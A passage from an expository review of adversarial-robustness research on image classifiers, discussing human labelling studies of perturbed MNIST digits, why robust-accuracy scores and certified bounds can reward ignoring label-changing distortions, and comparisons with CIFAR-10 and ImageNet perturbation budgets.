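| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the readers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The successful L0 attacks changed an average of 25.9 pixels, fewer than the 32 that Papernot and colleagues' attack needed to fool a network. People therefore still see the original digit when an attack changes about 30 pixels to fool a network, but not always when it changes them to fool people.

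Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful images to several networks, including Schott and colleagues' two reconstruction-based classifiers. The table gives the share on which each network agreed with people's new label:

| Network | L0 | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD training, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
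| PGD training, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended network agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The undefended network was also wrong on two-thirds of the images at 0.3, so the defences aren't the only cause of disagreement. The 0.3 column is based on few digits, because only about a fifth of those attacks succeeded. But in a separate test, agreement with people fell consistently as the adversarial training budget grew. Even budgets below 0.1 made a network worse on these images than ordinary training did.

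One possible reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly binary. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.7 and draw a new grey stroke at 0.3 on the black background. A person can see the new stroke, but it may not affect a network that rounds pixels or ignores those below a threshold.

### When tolerating a distortion is a mistake

Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct for every image within the distortion budget ε. If ε is larger than ε*, the smallest distortion that makes people read a different digit, then a network that keeps the original label on every image within the budget mislabels at least one of them, but doing so raises its robust accuracy.

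Tramèr and colleagues' results imply that people would do badly on this test. The readers gave a new label to 21 of the 100 digits altered automatically at 0.3, so their robust accuracy would have been at most 79%. On the digits altered by hand at 0.4, it would have been at most 12%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 89.3% at 0.3. The samples are small, but a score that high may require the network to ignore changes that people consider meaningful.

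The problem is clearest for a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its output matched the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

Smaller budgets don't remove the difficulty, because Lp distances don't match people's judgements. One change of length 2 might turn a 3 into a 5, while another of length 3 leaves it a 3. A network whose output stays the same for all changes up to length 3 will label the new 5 as a 3. If its output stays the same only for changes shorter than 2, the longer but harmless change can still cause an error.

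This mistake can go unnoticed on MNIST because the digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Very few of the images could be read as either a 3 or a 5, so a network can ignore the relevant strokes and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network could instead use the number of bright pixels as one clue. This number helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but it is little help in identifying an 8 in handwriting generally.

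Shifting and rotating the training digits made it harder to train networks to be robust at large perturbation budgets, and the networks' labels matched people's more often. Those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network on the images that people had relabelled.

The robustness that Tabacof and Valle noticed is probably not this kind of mistake. Schott and colleagues' attacks fooled an ordinary MNIST network at a median L-infinity distortion of 0.08, about a quarter of the smaller limit that Tramèr and colleagues used when they tested people. Tramèr and colleagues' results cast doubt mainly on the robustness of defended networks to much larger distortions.

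### Photographs that change their label

Neither Sen and colleagues nor Fezza and colleagues asked viewers to name the object in a photograph, so their experiments aren't directly comparable to the one on digits. The closest evidence is a 2018 experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, cited by Tramèr and colleagues, in which people labelled the small photographs in CIFAR-10. L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled them, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

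For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues give examples but no human study. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of length 22. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible in both photographs. They also cite an L-infinity change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain print; cat and shower curtain are both ImageNet classes. The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255, a quarter of that size. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is large enough to change what people read in some digits.

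### Classifier, picture or viewer

Tabacof and Valle displayed the distortions without the photographs, so contrast masking can't explain why the MNIST distortions looked stronger. They most likely looked stronger because they were ten to twelve times as large per pixel value. Their visibility therefore reflects the difference already measured and isn't separate evidence of robustness. It depends on image size and the attack as well as on the classifier.

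Whether people notice a distortion also depends on the picture and how they view it. If a digit classifier and a photograph classifier both fail at the same change per pixel value, the change would usually be easier to see on the digit, so judging by visibility would wrongly make the digit classifier seem more robust. Viewers' responses also depend on whether they can compare the image with the original and whether they have to spot a change or name the object.

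A better comparison would divide the distortion that fools the network by the distortion that changes people's label. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues' successful L0 attacks changed people's label by altering 25.9 pixels on average. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the average L2 length of these changes was at most √25.9, or about 5.1. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled an MNIST network with a distortion of 1.36 for the easiest target, which is at least 27% of that length. Their untargeted attack on Inception v3 needed a distortion of 0.32, which is less than 2% of the lengths that replaced the goldfinch and the hermit crab, if those lengths use the same pixel scale.

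This comparison is rough, because it uses two hand-picked photographs and much smaller changes might also have altered their labels. But the ImageNet share would reach 27% only if a distortion of about 1.2 changed what people see in a typical photograph. The median viewer of Sen and colleagues' macaw didn't even notice a PGD distortion until it was more than three times that size.
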